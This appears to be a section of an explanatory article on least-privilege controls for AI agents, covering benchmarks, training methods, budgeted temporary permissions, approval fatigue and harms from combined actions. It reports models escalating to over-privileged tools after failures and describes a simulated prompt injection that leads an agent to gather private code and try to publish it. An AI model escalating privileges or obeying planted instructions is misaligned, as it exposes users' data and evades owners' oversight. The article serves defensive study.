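Six of the 11 models chose excessive privilege in more than 30% of scenarios. Failed tool calls caused much of this. GPT-5.2 chose excessive privilege in 53 scenarios: on its first choice in five, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

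The test probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary work. Every low-privilege tool failed once, and the agent was told it could try other tools after a failure. Nobody had forbidden the powerful ones. But real services fail too, and an agent that switches to an administrator's tool after two timeouts is dangerous if it holds a token like the one at PocketOS. The researchers also removed scenarios where it was unclear which tool had more privilege, so the test can't show how models handle those.

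Ordinary safety training didn't reliably reduce excessive privilege. One method cut a small Qwen model's score on a test of harmful requests from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of excessive privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The training had taught it to refuse harmful requests, which is a different skill from choosing a tool with limited privileges for a legitimate request.

Yang and colleagues then told three small Qwen models to prefer the least powerful tool, avoid elevated permissions and retry at the same level before escalating. The models chose excessive privileges less often as a result, but the effect weakened after tools failed, when it was most needed.

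Training for this specific skill worked better. The researchers first showed the models good examples, then let them practise in simulated tasks. A model earned the full reward for finishing with low-privilege tools, a small reward for trying all of those tools before escalating, and a penalty for escalating too soon. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 65% to 27%. After training, the rate was 40% for Qwen3-4B and 19% for a version of it trained to reason at length. The models' scores on general tests barely changed.

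The practice tasks used the same pattern of errors as the test, so the models may partly have learned that a second attempt works. Even in the best result, about one choice in five was still excessive.

### Privileges that expand and return

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (October 2026), Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest showing the agent the drawbacks of each permission before it chooses. They start with a coding assistant connected to GitHub. With a common type of broad token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. It needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues in one repository.

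An earlier report described how an instruction in a public repository could make an agent with such a token read its user's private code and publish it. A token limited to reading one repository would prevent this, but the user's next task might be to fix a program in that repository, which requires write access.

Under the proposal, the agent permanently holds a small set of permissions. It can borrow others for a limited time, up to a maximum that its owner sets. Each borrowed permission uses up a budget for as long as the agent holds it, and the budget slowly refills. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission uses and can return permissions early. When the time or the budget runs out, a separate program takes them back, whether or not the agent cooperates.

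The price depends on the power of the permission and on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. Reading has a power of 1 and writing a power of 3. The forbidden combination is similar to Willison's lethal trifecta: untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. If the agent already has a share φ of those three, the cost per minute is

total power of borrowed permissions ÷ (1 − φ).

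The assistant has read public issues, which are untrusted, so φ is 1/3. Borrowing permission to read the public program's code costs 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to write gives the assistant a second part of the combination and raises φ to 2/3, so both permissions together cost (1 + 3) ÷ (1/3) = 12 units a minute. Repeated requests cost slightly more.

In the paper's example, the assistant reads for six minutes to find the fault, gets permission to write for another six, and then gives up both permissions. This comes to 93 units. Getting both permissions at the start for 20 minutes would come to 240 units and let the assistant write for more than three times as long.

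The assistant then receives a hostile instruction to collect private code and publish it. It gets temporary access to one private repository a minute. When it tries to publish, the system refuses because publishing would complete the forbidden combination. The budget runs out after eight repositories, and the owner receives a single odd request for 22 more. Parkinson and colleagues note that the fixed ban prevented the leak, while the budget only limited how much the agent could read.

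The ban continues after the agent gives up its access, because the private code is still in its context. Tansive's role switch in the Supabase example lacked this protection.

These figures come from a simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea. No real agent took part, so the simulation doesn't show whether models would take the prices into account. An attacker could also use up the budget to block legitimate work. The firm limits don't depend on the model's choices, but they work only if every route passes through the program that issues permissions. A token forgotten in a file, as at PocketOS, would bypass the budget.

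### Ambiguous tasks and wrongly blocked actions

All these systems need a clear task, but people often give vague instructions. If the clerk says "sort out Harlow Paper", the agent might need to pay an invoice, dispute it or correct an address. Rules that allow all three give the agent too much privilege, while rules based on a guess may block the action the clerk wanted. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can lead to overly broad rules.

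The agent can start with read-only permission and ask for more once it knows what it needs. *Incomparable Minima* notes that MCP recommends this approach. For consequential actions, the agent can also ask the clerk what they meant before any permission is requested. This takes a few seconds, and a human assistant would probably do the same.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) takes a stricter approach for coding agents. A model predicts the permissions for the whole task before it sees any file or tool output, and the host software turns the prediction into an upper limit. Any helper agents get their permissions from within that limit. Hostile text that the agent reads later can't influence the prediction, but neither can useful information, such as the fact that the fault is in another program.

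Wrongly blocked actions therefore result partly from deciding early, and their rate varies a lot between systems. On two-tool tasks, IsolateGPT flagged 18.3% of legitimate work as an attack, while SEAgent flagged none. People who meet many false refusals will look for a way around the system, most likely by giving the agent a broad token. A company should therefore measure refusals on its own tasks and, before enforcing its rules, run them in a mode that only records what they would block.

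### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve each extra permission leaves the decision to someone who may be busy. Parkinson and colleagues cite a coding agent maker whose users approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but people who approve nearly everything are likely to miss the rare request they should refuse.

Progent helps mainly by reducing the number of approval requests. Only 6% of its rule updates in the AgentDojo tests added permissions, so an agent with 50 updates a day would produce about three requests, few enough for someone to read. Progent also performed well when nobody refused a request, so it depends less on careful approval than a system that requires approval for every call.

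Parkinson and colleagues recommend basing the wording of the request on facts the permission system holds, such as the original task and the access requested. If the agent explains its own request, an attacker who controls the agent also controls the explanation. A request stating that the agent is summarising issues and has requested access to 22 private repositories should make most owners suspicious.

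### Harm from steps that are each allowed

An agent can do damage without breaking any single rule. An accounts agent that may pay up to £1,000 without approval can pay out £9,000 in ten payments of £900. Similarly, an agent that may read the salary file for one task and send messages outside the company for another could leak salaries. Surapani and colleagues describe limiting such combinations of actions as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

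Limits on totals are easier to enforce. The payment service can cap what the agent spends in a day, however the agent divides the payments. Combinations of reading and sending are harder to restrict because someone has to anticipate them. One of SEAgent's policies blocks sensitive personal data from reaching the tool that sends email, but because it covers only that tool, it wouldn't stop the agent from posting the salary file to a chat channel.

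Several agents with sensible individual roles can also hold a dangerous combination of permissions, such as when one can read salaries and another can write to customers. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations before the agents go into use, so that the company can redesign their permissions or add an approval step between them.

Elastic least privilege bans whole combinations, which protects against unforeseen attacks but also blocks some legitimate work. A programmer who wants to publish private code needs an agent that can read the code and write to a public repository. If the agent has also read public issues, the ban applies. Parkinson and colleagues would let the owner approve that one use, or have a trusted program clean the code and pass it to a separate session. Starting a fresh session isn't enough if the agent reads the same private code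 and public issues again.
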